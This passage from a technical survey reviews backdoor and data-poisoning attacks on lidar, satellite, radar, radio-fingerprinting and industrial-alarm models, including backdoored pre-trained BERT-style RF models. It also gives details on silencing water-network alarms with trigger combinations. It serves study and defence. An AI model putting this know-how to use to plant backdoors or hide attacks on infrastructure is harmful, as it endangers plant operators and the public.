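| PointPillars | 46% | 90% | 53% | 86% |
| MVX-Net, lidar and camera | 63% | 96% | 82% | 80% |

Combining lidar with camera images did not protect MVX-Net from this attack. It made the error as often as the other detectors, even though the attackers had left the camera images in its training data unchanged.

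Chaturvedi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier attacks around their own sign to keep the conditions equal. The low figures for those attacks therefore show only that the older ways of imitating a trigger in a file worked poorly with this sign. How well the ball on the roof would have worked remains unknown from this comparison.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues define success as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, but many of the rates are exact fractions of 49, such as 93.87% (46 of 49) and 79.59% (39 of 49), as if they had counted successes in 49 recordings. If so, each rate rests on far fewer than 500 samples and could easily be off by several points. A version of the attack that removes the box entirely has a simpler measure, the share of boxes that disappear, which was 95% on VoxelNet.

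The small sample matters most for the paper's central claim that the training data must imitate the material accurately. On MVX-Net, success was 96% with realistic brightness, 92% with random brightness, 82% with none and 80% with one fixed value. The gap between realistic and random brightness would be two recordings out of 49, so random variation may prepare a detector for a real surface almost as well as a physical model does.

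The real sign's material made a larger difference. Titanium dioxide worked 96% of the time, copper 78% and aluminium 37%. Paper signs worked 46% to 51% of the time, so an ordinary sign in a car's rear window might sometimes set off the backdoor by accident. Aluminium did worse than paper, which fits the explanation that smooth metal reflects the beam away from the sensor.

### Satellite and aerial photographs

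Each pixel from a satellite or aircraft camera records sunlight reflected by an area of ground. A trigger therefore has to be a pattern that is visible from above and large enough to affect the pixels.

Brewer, Lin and Runfola published the first backdoor study on satellite images in 2022, using images of land use and road quality. Their trigger was a 25 × 25 pixel white square. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) considered this trigger too easy to see and tested it again on two other datasets, with 30% of the training images poisoned.

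On AID, a collection of 10,000 pictures, the square caused a wrong label 94% to 99.6% of the time. On the smaller UC Merced collection, it worked only about 45% of the time on three of four networks, and their clean accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points. The attack changed each label to the next one in the list, so the network had to learn a different wrong answer for each of 21 classes. With 1,050 training pictures, it had only about 15 poisoned examples per class to learn from.

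Dräger and colleagues proposed a trigger that people would find hard to see. A wavelet transform separates a picture into a coarse version, which holds the broad areas of light and dark, and the fine detail. The researchers mixed the coarse version of each poisoned picture with that of a trigger picture,

new coarse version = 0.6 × original + 0.4 × trigger,

and then put the original detail back. One of their trigger pictures consisted of slices from ten different kinds of landscape. On UC Merced, it caused a wrong label 88% to 92% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

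The difference was larger for networks that assign a land type to every pixel. The white square changed the labels of at most 42% of the pixels, and usually far fewer, probably because it covers only a small part of the scene. The wavelet trigger, which alters the whole picture, caused errors in 83% to 90% of the pixels. The main results don't include an error rate for clean networks on the altered pictures, so the blending itself may have caused some of these errors.

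Pixel size affects how well such a test represents a trigger on the ground. A pixel in UC Merced is 0.3 metres wide on the ground, so the white square would be 7.5 metres wide, about the size of a large tarpaulin. AID has pixels of 0.5 to 8 metres, so the same square would be 12.5 to 200 metres wide. A 15-centimetre sticker, large enough to be a trigger on a road sign, would cover only a quarter of one UC Merced pixel and would blend into its surroundings.

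Even a tarpaulin of the right size would not match the white square in the image file. The square is equally white in every picture and lines up exactly with the pixels, while a tarpaulin collects dirt and shadows, and haze weakens its contrast. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* that the changing viewpoint and changes in the scene over time are the two main obstacles to physical evasion attacks from the ground. Both apply equally to physical triggers. A plain white square would also resemble many ordinary objects, since white roofs are common.

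The digital tests with the white square are therefore weak evidence that a physical trigger could work. The wavelet tests show what an attacker could do by altering files between the satellite and the model. They are no evidence that a physical trigger could work, because nobody can physically change the broad light and dark areas of a landscape. The tests by Jin and colleagues in 2026, in which fine-tuning activated a backdoor in a satellite model, also used stored images.

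### Synthetic aperture radar

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it collects along its path into one picture. It works at night and through cloud, and produces a sharper picture than a stationary radar. A trigger has to change the echoes, for example with a metal reflector that appears as a bright spot.

The published backdoors change the finished picture instead. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe their attack in *CMo-IABA* as the first backdoor attack on networks that classify SAR images. Their trigger is a pattern of random noise, chosen by a search algorithm to make the attack succeed often while changing the picture little and preserving the network's ordinary accuracy. In tests on pictures of ships and military vehicles, using six types of network, the attack did better than five earlier ones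 designed for other kinds of images.

To produce such a pattern from the ground, an attacker would have to shape the echoes so that the radar's processing turned them into the right noise. Zeng and colleagues' results give little evidence of whether this is possible. But they are relevant to data poisoning, because people find SAR images hard to read and may not notice small changes.

Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together but each keeps its own images and shares only changes to the model. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes how an attacker could compromise one participant, for instance by feeding its sensor false signals, and so plant a trigger in the shared model. The other participants can't inspect the poisoned images because they never receive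 them.

Work on physical attacks against SAR has concentrated on evasion attacks, and even these have been tested only on computers. *SAAIPAA* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) stated in November 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition, and its October 2026 revision repeats this. *SAR-PATT* (2025) calls its attack physical, but Lemeire and colleagues note that it relies on a simulator. In April 2026, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) still described physical use of its method only as a strong possibility.

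Lemeire and colleagues also used simulation to calculate how four metal corner reflectors on and around a vehicle would change its radar image. A reflector's echo depends strongly on the radar's direction, which the attacker may not know, so the team pointed one toward each quarter of the compass. This fooled two common networks more than 80% of the time, and the average success rate rose to 99.2% when the attacker knew the direction.

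They also point out that one well-known earlier method can place its changes in the radar shadow behind an object. No signal reaches that area, so nothing there can return an echo, which makes such a change impossible to produce on the ground even though it is easy to make in a file.

A backdoor might need less precision because a simple bright spot could serve as the trigger, but no one has tested this on a real SAR system. Researchers have tried physical triggers on radar that senses people's movements (see the next section).

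### The strongest evidence for each sensor

None of these sensors has had as much physical testing as visible-light cameras. In the table, "simulated" means researchers calculated how a real object would affect the sensor, and "digital" means they edited stored data.

| Sensor | Strongest evidence | Source | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Physical | Yin and colleagues | 94% to 98% of cars misreported or missed | Two sites, both in warm weather |
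| Lidar | Physical | Chaturvedi and colleagues | 90% to 96% success at shrinking boxes | One type of sign, and perhaps only about 50 recordings per rate |
| Satellite or aerial camera | Digital | Dräger and colleagues | Wrong labels for up to 99.6% of pictures | 30% of the training data poisoned, and no trigger on the ground |
| SAR, backdoor | Digital | Zeng and colleagues | More effective than five earlier attacks | Noise added to finished pictures |
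| SAR, evasion attack | Simulated | Lemeire and colleagues | Over 80% success from unknown directions on two networks | No test with a real radar, and no backdoor |

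## Triggers in radio signals

Unlike the networks that classify radar images, many models read radio samples directly. A receiver measures the incoming wave thousands or millions of times a second and stores each measurement as two numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). The pair gives the strength of the wave and its position in its cycle at that moment:

amplitude = √(I² + Q²), and phase = the angle between the I axis and the point (I, Q).

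Radio receivers often record a signal as pairs of numbers that give its amplitude and phase. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.6) has an amplitude of 1 and a phase of 36.9 degrees. A trigger is a pattern in these numbers, which can shift the phase, change the amplitude or add a faint second signal. People can't easily check radio recordings by eye because noise and reception constantly change the numbers.

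### Three tasks and the cost of an error

A transmitter sends data by changing its wave in an agreed way, called modulation. The scheme 8PSK switches between eight phases at a constant amplitude, while 16QAM uses 16 combinations of phase and amplitude. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme of an unknown signal. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) list uses for these classifiers in managing the radio spectrum, investigating interference, and military jamming and deception.

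RF fingerprinting recognises an individual transmitter by the slight changes that small manufacturing flaws make to its signal. A network can use it to verify a device's identity. RF sensing detects people and movements from how they reflect radio waves. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that detect intruders, monitor breathing in care homes and recognise gestures.

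| Task | Error | Possible consequence for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation classification | Wrong scheme | A receiver that adapts to the scheme can't decode the message, or an interference search starts with the wrong kind of transmitter |
| RF fingerprinting | Wrong device | The network admits a stranger's device or rejects one of its own |
| RF sensing | Wrong activity, or none | Nobody helps after a fall, or guards rush to an empty room |

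### The first radio backdoor

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, introduced the first backdoor attack on a radio classifier. Their trigger rotates every I/Q pair by the same angle θ:

I′ = I cos θ + Q sin θ

Q′ = −I sin θ + Q cos θ

A phase trigger with θ = 10 degrees changes the pair (0.8, 0.6) to (0.892, 0.452). The phase drops from 36.9 to 26.9 degrees, but the amplitude is still 1, so a power meter would show no difference. An amplitude trigger changes the signal's strength but not its phase. For example, making the original pair 5% stronger gives (0.84, 0.63).

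Researchers trained a network to tell 8PSK from 16QAM using simulated signals. They rotated some of the 16QAM signals and labelled them 8PSK. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the network mistook more than 90% of rotated 16QAM signals for 8PSK at every noise level they tested. Its accuracy on ordinary signals hardly changed.

A fixed phase rotation may be a poor trigger outside a simulation, because the phase also changes with distance. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the receiver 3.5 millimetres farther from the transmitter rotates the phase by about 10 degrees. Unless the receiver corrects for this, ordinary signals could activate the backdoor by accident, and signals carrying the trigger could fail to activate it.

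The paper's test of a defence suggests that the phase was steadier in the simulated data. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained the network on randomly rotated signals, its accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated the signals it tested. Extra rotation should have made little difference if the phases had already varied freely. The researchers rejected the defence because of this loss of accuracy and did not report whether it stopped the trigger.

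Huang and colleagues later removed the need for false labels. They slightly changed signals that used BPSK, a simple two-phase scheme. The changed signals still looked like BPSK, but the network processed them much like 8PSK signals with a trigger. After training on them, the network mistook almost all triggered 8PSK signals for BPSK. This was also a simulation, which assumed that the trigger reached the receiver unchanged.

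### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

A power amplifier strengthens a signal before it reaches the antenna. Above a certain limit, it flattens the signal's peaks, which is called clipping. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2025) uses extra clipping as a trigger. The attacker strengthens the parts of a signal just below the limit, so the amplifier clips more of the signal than usual. The resulting distortion resembles what amplifiers normally produce.

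With 5% of the training signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels (dB), where the signal is about six times as strong as the noise. The rotation attack needed 12% poisoning to reach the same success rate, and another earlier attack, which adds a fixed random pattern, needed 15%. With 5% poisoning, the new attack stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, while the older ones fell below 80% and 70% at the noisiest levels. Accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2% of that of a model trained without poisoning.

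Despite the word "physical" in the title, all these results come from simulation, with no real amplifier or antenna. The word refers to changing the signals before transmission instead of editing the stored recordings. The attacker has to be able to:

- change signals before they reach the transmitter's amplifier while the developer is collecting training data
- change the labels of those signals
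- probe the amplifier with test signals in order to predict its distortion
- transmit the predicted distortion at the same time as the legitimate signal when the model is in use.

Salmi and Bogucka argue that this is more practical than breaking into a stored data set. But changing the labels usually requires access to that data set or to the people who label it. A contractor who records and labels the training signals would have that access. Their claim that the radio path does not affect the trigger is more doubtful. They rely on Davaslioglu and Sagduyu for it, but that study tested a rotation of the signal itself, and this trigger is a faint distortion sent separately.

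The same researchers tried another trigger in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026). They estimated which part of a signal most influences a classifier's answer and added the trigger there. This simulation included a radio path with several reflections. The table shows attack success with about 4% poisoning.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Trigger in the most influential part | Noise at random places | Fixed random pattern |
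|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 68.7% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| −4 dB | 70.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 dB | 79.4% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| 16 dB | 80.3% | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The new attack did clearly better only in heavy noise, where its results need the most caution. The trigger was at least 15 dB weaker than the signal around it, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of −16 dB it was at least 31 dB weaker than the noise, a factor of more than 1,000. The paper doesn't report how often a classifier without the backdoor chooses the attacker's label in such noise, so some of the 68.7% may come from a tendency to choose that label for any very noisy signal.

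### Backdoors in pre-trained fingerprinting models

Labelled recordings of individual transmitters are scarce, but developers can download a general model that someone else has trained on unlabelled signals and add a small classifier for their own devices. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker takes a clean model, retrains it to add a backdoor, and publishes it as an improved version, without ever seeing the developers' devices, data or labels.

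A pre-trained model converts each signal into a list of numbers, and the buyer's classifier uses that list to identify the device. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to output one fixed list for each of eight triggers. They made the lists very different so that almost any classifier would assign them to several devices. Each trigger was a short pattern of random noise with less than 1% of the signal's power.

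They tested nine versions of such models on five datasets of real recordings from Wi-Fi and LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices. The table shows results for a version of BERT, a language model design they adapted to radio samples.

| Collection | Devices | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Triggered signals given a wrong name | Different devices named with eight triggers |
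|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 92.6% | 89.1% | 92.8% | 7 |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 8 |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% | 6 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 84.5% | 6 |
| The researchers' own (LoRa) | 10 | 63.6% | 69.6% | 90.5% | 4 |

With ten devices, such triggers can cause an error rate of at most about 90%, because a model that labels every signal as device 3 is still right about the signals from device 3. The triggers did little harm without the backdoor. When the researchers added them to signals for clean models, accuracy dropped by less than 6 points. But the error rates in the table also include ordinary mistakes. On the researchers' own collection, the clean model misidentified about 36% of signals without any trigger.

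An attacker who only wants the network to reject its own devices can use any trigger that produces a wrong name. Impersonating a particular device is harder because the attacker can't know in advance which name each trigger will produce. They would have to try the triggers on the buyer's system, and perhaps none would produce that device's name. Zhao and colleagues added the triggers to stored recordings, so their tests don't show how well a transmitted trigger would work.

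Good accuracy on a buyer's own devices is little evidence that a model is clean. About half of the backdoored models were at least as accurate as the clean ones, and the largest drop in accuracy was about five points. The triggers mostly kept working after the models were retrained on clean data, and the error rate dropped slightly for BERT only when the researchers retrained 60% of its weights.

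This attack depends on a buyer downloading an altered copy of the model. Buyers can protect themselves by getting the model from its original publisher and checking the file's checksum. They can also require a cryptographic key in addition to the radio fingerprint, so that a device isn't admitted just because the model misidentifies it.

Larger models may be riskier. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, models with 2.3 million weights could hold more triggers than models with 0.6 million. The survey *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that attackers could hide backdoors in the spare capacity of wireless models with billions of weights.

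A model can repeatedly mistake one device for another without having a backdoor. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) found that when conditions change, ordinary models often mistake a device for one particular other device. Models trained on raw signals also confuse a device's own flaws with features of its surroundings. An investigator would need to rule out such causes before suspecting an attack.

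### A metal plate in front of a radar

Millimetre-wave radar can recognise gestures from a few metres away. It sends out pulses whose frequency rises steadily, so by the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. Han and colleagues give the difference as

f = 2dS / c,

where d is the distance to the object, S is how fast the frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 50 MHz every microsecond, a hand 1.6 metres away produces a difference of about 533 kHz. Software works out speed from phase changes between pulses, and direction from differences between the radar's antennas.

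*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) tested a physical trigger on a radar that works at 76 to 81 GHz. The trigger was a thin aluminium square, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, taped to the body of the person making the gesture. The metal reflects radio waves strongly, which changes the radar's maps of distance and direction. The model reads 32 of these maps for each gesture.

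Three people made six hand gestures at 12 positions in a dormitory hallway, 40 times each, for 8,640 recordings. A model trained on clean data recognised 99.4% of test gestures. Bi and colleagues then carried out the attack in a classroom. Their attacker could contribute poisoned training recordings and knew the general design of the model, but couldn't alter the model or the operator's stored data.

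| Real gesture | Gesture the attacker wanted | Attack success rate | Any wrong gesture | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Pull | Over 80% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Left swipe | Right swipe | Over 80% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Push | Right swipe | Over 60% | About 85% | Over 90% |
| Push | Anticlockwise turn | Over 70% | About 90% | Over 90% |

The attack worked best between gestures that follow the same path in opposite directions. The reported figures are averages over 30 training runs at an "injection rate" of 0.4, with 8 of the 32 maps altered in each poisoned recording. The paper doesn't say whether the rate refers to all recordings or only to those of one gesture, so it is hard to tell how much poisoned data the attacker needs.

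Both sizes of plate worked about equally well. Hiding the plate under clothing lowered the success rate only from 84% to 82%, but placing it badly, for example on the leg, lowered the rate to 66%. The researchers then tested their best model with the attacker in different positions. The trigger worked at every angle up to 30 degrees to either side, including angles missing from the training data. It failed a few times when they varied the distance between 0.8 and 2 metres.

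Bi and colleagues describe the attack as very stealthy, but the model's error rate on ordinary gestures rose from 0.6% to between 5% and 10%, which an operator who had seen the clean model would probably notice. They also give no error rate for a clean model when someone wears the plate, so the metal itself may have caused some of the errors. People often carry metal objects of about this size, such as phones, and the researchers didn't test whether one in the right place could set off the backdoor by accident.

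### Fading, noise and timing

Radio waves reach a receiver by several paths, some of them reflected from walls and other objects. These waves can strengthen or cancel one another, an effect known as fading. If an attacker sends the trigger from a separate antenna, the receiver gets

h × signal + g × trigger + noise,

where h and g describe the two radio paths. Each path changes the amplitude and phase of what it carries.

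If an attacker adds the pair (0.05, −0.05) to the signal pair (0.8, 0.6), the result without fading is (0.85, 0.55). If the trigger travels half a wavelength farther, about 6 centimetres at 2.4 GHz, it arrives as (−0.05, 0.05) and the result is (0.75, 0.65). A model that has learned the trigger only in its first form may not recognise it in the second. A trigger in the transmitter's own signal avoids part of this problem because it travels the same path as the signal.

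Attackers can also train a model to respond to a trigger despite fading. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) simulated two transmitters that send pictures to one receiver, which reconstructs and classifies them. The trigger passed through its own random fading during both training and use. It made the receiver misclassify pictures from one transmitter, though less often when the trigger was weaker. Pictures from the other transmitter received the attacker's label about 10% of the time, which is chance level.

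Timing had a larger effect. When the trigger started earlier or later than in training, the attack's success rate also fell to about chance. Sagduyu and colleagues solved this by varying the start time during training. With a trigger ten times weaker than the signal and 10% poisoning, the attack kept 94.6% of its original success rate over a range of five time steps and 91.5% over ten.

A real receiver adds further timing errors because it has to work out when a transmission starts. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) explains that receivers often do this by waiting for the signal's energy to exceed a threshold. A high threshold delays detection, and a low one causes false starts. A classifier that reads 128 pairs at a time may therefore begin anywhere in a pattern, or receive only part of it.

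An attack can still work after transmission over a real radio path. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested evasion attacks with real transmissions over up to 16 feet (about 5 metres). Classifier performance on normal and altered signals changed by less than 1% over the tested distances, although the signal became 11.8 dB weaker. But these distances were short, and transmission might affect a backdoor trigger differently from an evasion attack.

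Fading or noise can be the trigger. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) simulated a system that sends pictures by radio and reconstructs them at the other end. The system produced a picture the attacker had chosen when the signal met a certain kind of fading or level of noise. The attacker doesn't have to transmit anything to cause the error, but can't choose when it happens if relying on natural conditions. The attacker also needs full control of the training.

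### How defences performed

Most defences tried on radio models come from work on images. Activation clustering compares the activations that training examples with the same label produce in the network's last hidden layer. Examples that really belong to another class may form a separate group.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a form of clustering to separate clean and poisoned signals with more than 98% accuracy when 80 signals were poisoned. However, they trained the final step on signals known to be clean or poisoned, which a defender rarely has. They also tried a statistical test for unusual signals. With 48 poisoned signals per label, the difference it measured was too small to be useful, but the test worked better with 480.

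Huang and colleagues grouped the signals without known examples. Their method reliably detected their own attack when the trigger was large enough for the attack to work well. But they had poisoned 40% of the signals with the target label, which made the poisoned group easy to find.

Clustering failed on the amplifier attack. Salmi and Bogucka measured a separation of about 0.07 between clean and triggered signals, but successful detection would need more than 0.4. In their second paper, they compared three defences on three attacks. Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion that flags a label if an unusually small pattern can produce it. STRIP checks whether the model's answer stays the same when other signals are mixed into the input.

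| Trigger | Neural Cleanse score (above 2 is suspicious) | STRIP confidence | Detected by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at random places | 1.1 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Fixed random pattern | 2.6 | 95% | 72.2% |
| Trigger in the most influential part | 0.92 to 1.13 | 54% | 8.2% |

All three defences detected the fixed pattern fairly well and mostly missed the other two triggers. The results for the third trigger need checking, because Salmi and Bogucka report the same Neural Cleanse range and nearly the same STRIP results as those for the amplifier attack. Two different triggers in separate simulations would be unlikely to produce such similar results, so the papers may not provide independent evidence.

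STRIP also showed little difference between backdoored and clean fingerprinting models in most of the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Isolation forest, a general method for finding unusual data, did not reliably flag the triggered signals either.

A model can also be trained to ignore triggers. Sagduyu and colleagues added random triggers to training signals but kept the correct labels, and they report that this protected the receiver even though the defender didn't know the attacker's exact pattern. Someone who buys a finished model would have to retrain it to use this defense. For radar, Bi and colleagues suggest training on correctly labeled recordings of people wearing metal plates, and also using a separate model to detect the plates. They have not tested either idea.

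## Triggers in telemetry that silence or falsify alarms

Cyberattacks on water networks and power stations are rare, so owners seldom have enough recorded examples to train a model to recognise them. Many instead train a model on normal telemetry and raise an alarm when new readings don't fit. A backdoor in such a model can keep the alarm silent while a tank overflows. Other models forecast the next readings, and a backdoor in these can suppress an alarm or cause a false one.

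### How a reconstruction alarm works

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It can do this well only if it has learned how the readings depend on one another, for example that flow rises when a pump starts. Because it trains on normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings accurately and unusual ones poorly. For d channels, a common measure of the reconstruction error is

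E = (1/d) × Σ (reading − rebuilt reading)²,

and the alarm sounds when E exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold high enough that normal operation rarely sets off the alarm.

A hypothetical pumping station has four channels: the tank level (0 for empty to 1 for full), the pipe pressure on a similar scale, and the states of pumps A and B (1 for running, 0 for off). The pumps never run together, and the threshold is 0.01. The trigger is a false report that both pumps are running.

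| Situation | Level, pressure, pump A, pump B | Rebuilt readings | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.60, 0.50, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.0005 | No |
| Tank too full | 0.95, 0.50, 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.54, 0.96, 0.03 | 0.0235 | Yes |
| Tank too full, with trigger, backdoored model | 0.95, 0.50, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.53, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.0046 | No |
| Tank too full, with trigger, honest model | 0.95, 0.50, 1, 1 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.1838 | Yes |

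In the second row, nearly all the error comes from the tank level, which the model rebuilds as 0.65 because its training data included no tank that full. In the third row, the backdoored model rebuilds both the high level and the impossible pump states fairly closely, so the error stays below the threshold. The same false report would produce a much larger error in a model without the backdoor, because the pump states are themselves abnormal.

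### Silencing the alarm of a water network

Walita, Erba and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor in an alarm of this kind, in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2023). They used BATADAL, a public data set based on a real water network with seven tanks, 11 pumps and five valves. Each row holds 43 readings from one moment. The training record has 48,107 rows of normal operation, and the test records contain 14 attacks, some of which make tanks overflow or run empty.

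Their main trigger was a combination of twelve on/off states of pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, 4,008 never occurred in the training record. In 2% to 20% of the normal rows, they kept the sensor readings but replaced the twelve states with an unused combination. During an attack, they changed the states reported to the detector in the same way. The pumps don't have to switch, but the attacker needs access to both the training data and the live reports.

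An unused combination makes a good trigger because no clean row contradicts what the model learns about it. The poisoned rows also pair the combination with sensor readings from many moments, so the model probably learns that almost any readings are normal when the combination is present.

The table shows the average recall over the 14 attacks, which is the share of attack readings that set off the alarm.

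| Detector and trigger | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Honest detector, no trigger | 0.58 |
| Random unused combination, in rows added to the training record | 0.45 |
| Random unused combination, in existing rows | 0.48 |
| Unused combination chosen by a search on the detector | 0.19 |
| Unused combination of states under a single controller | 0.52 |

Choosing the combination carefully mattered more than how the researchers inserted it. An attacker who controlled only one of the plant's controllers gained little.

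The best version of the backdoor hid some attacks almost completely. In four attacks, the detector without the backdoor flagged at least 93% of the readings, while the backdoored one flagged 5% to 13%. For two other attacks, recall fell from about a third to zero. Recall for another two barely changed, falling from 89% to 84% for one and 83% for the other.

The average of 0.19 makes the backdoor look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice, because Walita and colleagues reported the best result from four poisoning rates for each attack. A real attacker would have to choose one rate in advance. The paper's abstract also gives a fall in recall of 0.477, but this comes from a separate set of attack readings, of which the clean detector flagged 99.9% and the backdoored one 52.2% on average. On the 14 attacks, recall fell by 0.39.

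The backdoor also weakened the detector when the trigger was absent. On the original test records, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.9%, but recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Because most readings are normal, an owner who checked only accuracy could miss the change, but would have a good chance of noticing it by replaying known attacks.

This general weakening explains part of the low recall with the trigger. Replacing twelve readings may also have erased some traces of the attacks. Walita and colleagues did not test the honest detector on attack readings with the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor alone.

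### Checking for impossible combinations

Because the trigger is rare, the defender can also check for it simply. Only 88 of the 4,096 combinations occurred in the clean training record, so a short program could list those 88 and report any other combination, regardless of the autoencoder's error. In the hypothetical pumping station, it would report both pumps running at once.

The list of combinations has to come from a trusted record, because a list made from poisoned data would include the trigger. An engineer could still find the trigger by reading through the poisoned list, because with 5% of the rows poisoned, one combination that the plant never uses would appear about 2,400 times.

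Maintenance and emergencies can produce new combinations, so the check will cause some false alarms. It also misses triggers made of sensor values instead of on/off states. When Walita and colleagues tried such a trigger, recall on their separate test set fell from 0.999 to 0.718. Physical rules provide another check that doesn't depend on the model, such as whether a tank's level matches its inflow and outflow.

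Walita and colleagues discuss defences from image recognition but tested none of them. They think activation clustering would suit their detector. They expect pruning, which removes little-used neurons, to work poorly because an autoencoder needs its few inner neurons to rebuild the readings.

### Poisoning for one planned attack

Earlier work poisoned plant alarms without a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studied detectors that owners regularly retrain on field data. The attacker gradually shifts the readings of a few sensors until the detector accepts the planned attack. For example, the attack may report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it.

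The attacker looks for poisoned sequences that minimize the retrained detector's error on the planned attack. These sequences must not set off the alarm, because the owner retrains only on readings that caused no alarm. Normal readings must not set it off either. To find such sequences, the attacker has to know in advance what readings the attack will produce. Kravchik and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the detector's weights and how often the owner retrains it.

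The trained detector then treats the planned readings as normal whenever they occur, even if an accident causes them. A backdoor hides an incident only while the trigger is present, but the attacker doesn't have to predict the incident's readings.

Walita and colleagues tested whether this kind of poisoning also hides attacks other than the planned one. For each of seven attacks recorded at a water treatment testbed in Singapore, they poisoned a detector to miss that attack and tested it on the other six. In 26 of the 42 cases, the detector missed the other attack completely, and in the remaining 16 it detected the attack completely. Poisoning for any one of three attacks that raised a tank's level too far hid all six others.

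This older method worked in most cases, but Walita and colleagues correctly conclude that an attacker can't rely on it for unplanned attacks. Their own backdoor also left some attacks easy to detect. They could not reproduce the older method's performance on BATADAL, so the two methods have not been compared on the same plant.

Kravchik and colleagues also describe an alarm rule that affects how long a trigger has to work. At each moment, the detector takes the largest error among its channels. It raises an alarm only if this value stays above the threshold for a whole window of readings:

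alarm if min over the window of (max over the channels of |reading − rebuilt reading|) > threshold.

The rule prevents a brief spike from causing a false alarm, but a backdoor could silence the alarm by working just once in each window. Hiding an object from the camera alarm in the earlier example was much harder, because the trigger had to work in most frames.

### Network traffic

An intrusion detector monitors the telemetry of a computer network, such as the size, timing and contents of data packets. Intruders write their own packets, so they can include a trigger without falsifying a sensor's readings. The trigger must leave the packets valid, as in TrojAI's network security round, or the receiving computer will reject them.

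Encrypting traffic hides its contents from the detector but doesn't prevent this kind of attack. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about forecasting, describes an earlier attack called BPoET on models that classify encrypted traffic. The trigger is padding, extra data that makes a packet longer. An owner could remove unnecessary padding before the traffic reaches the detector, but this would also remove information the detector may use.

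Methods for finding backdoors in image models may not work on these detectors. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that succeed in one field often fail in another, and that the TrojAI teams had to do substantial work each time they changed fields. An owner should therefore test any such method, including weight analysis, on traffic models before relying on it.

### How a false forecast affects an alarm

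A forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones. Some alarms go off when the forecast crosses a limit, which gives the operator time to act. Others compare each forecast with what the sensor later measures and go off when the two differ too much. A false forecast affects these two kinds of alarm differently.

Suppose a model forecasts the level of a tank. One alarm sounds when the forecast is above 90%, and another when the measured level differs from the forecast by more than 10 percentage points.

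| Situation | Forecast | Later measurement | Limit alarm | Difference alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 70% | 72% | No | No |
| Tank overfilling | 94% | 96% | Yes | No |
| Tank overfilling, trigger lowers the forecast | 78% | 96% | No | Yes, but late |
| Normal operation, trigger raises the forecast | 95% | 72% | False alarm | False alarm |
| Sudden leak | 70% | 45% | No | Yes |
| Sudden leak, trigger lowers the forecast | 48% | 45% | No | No |

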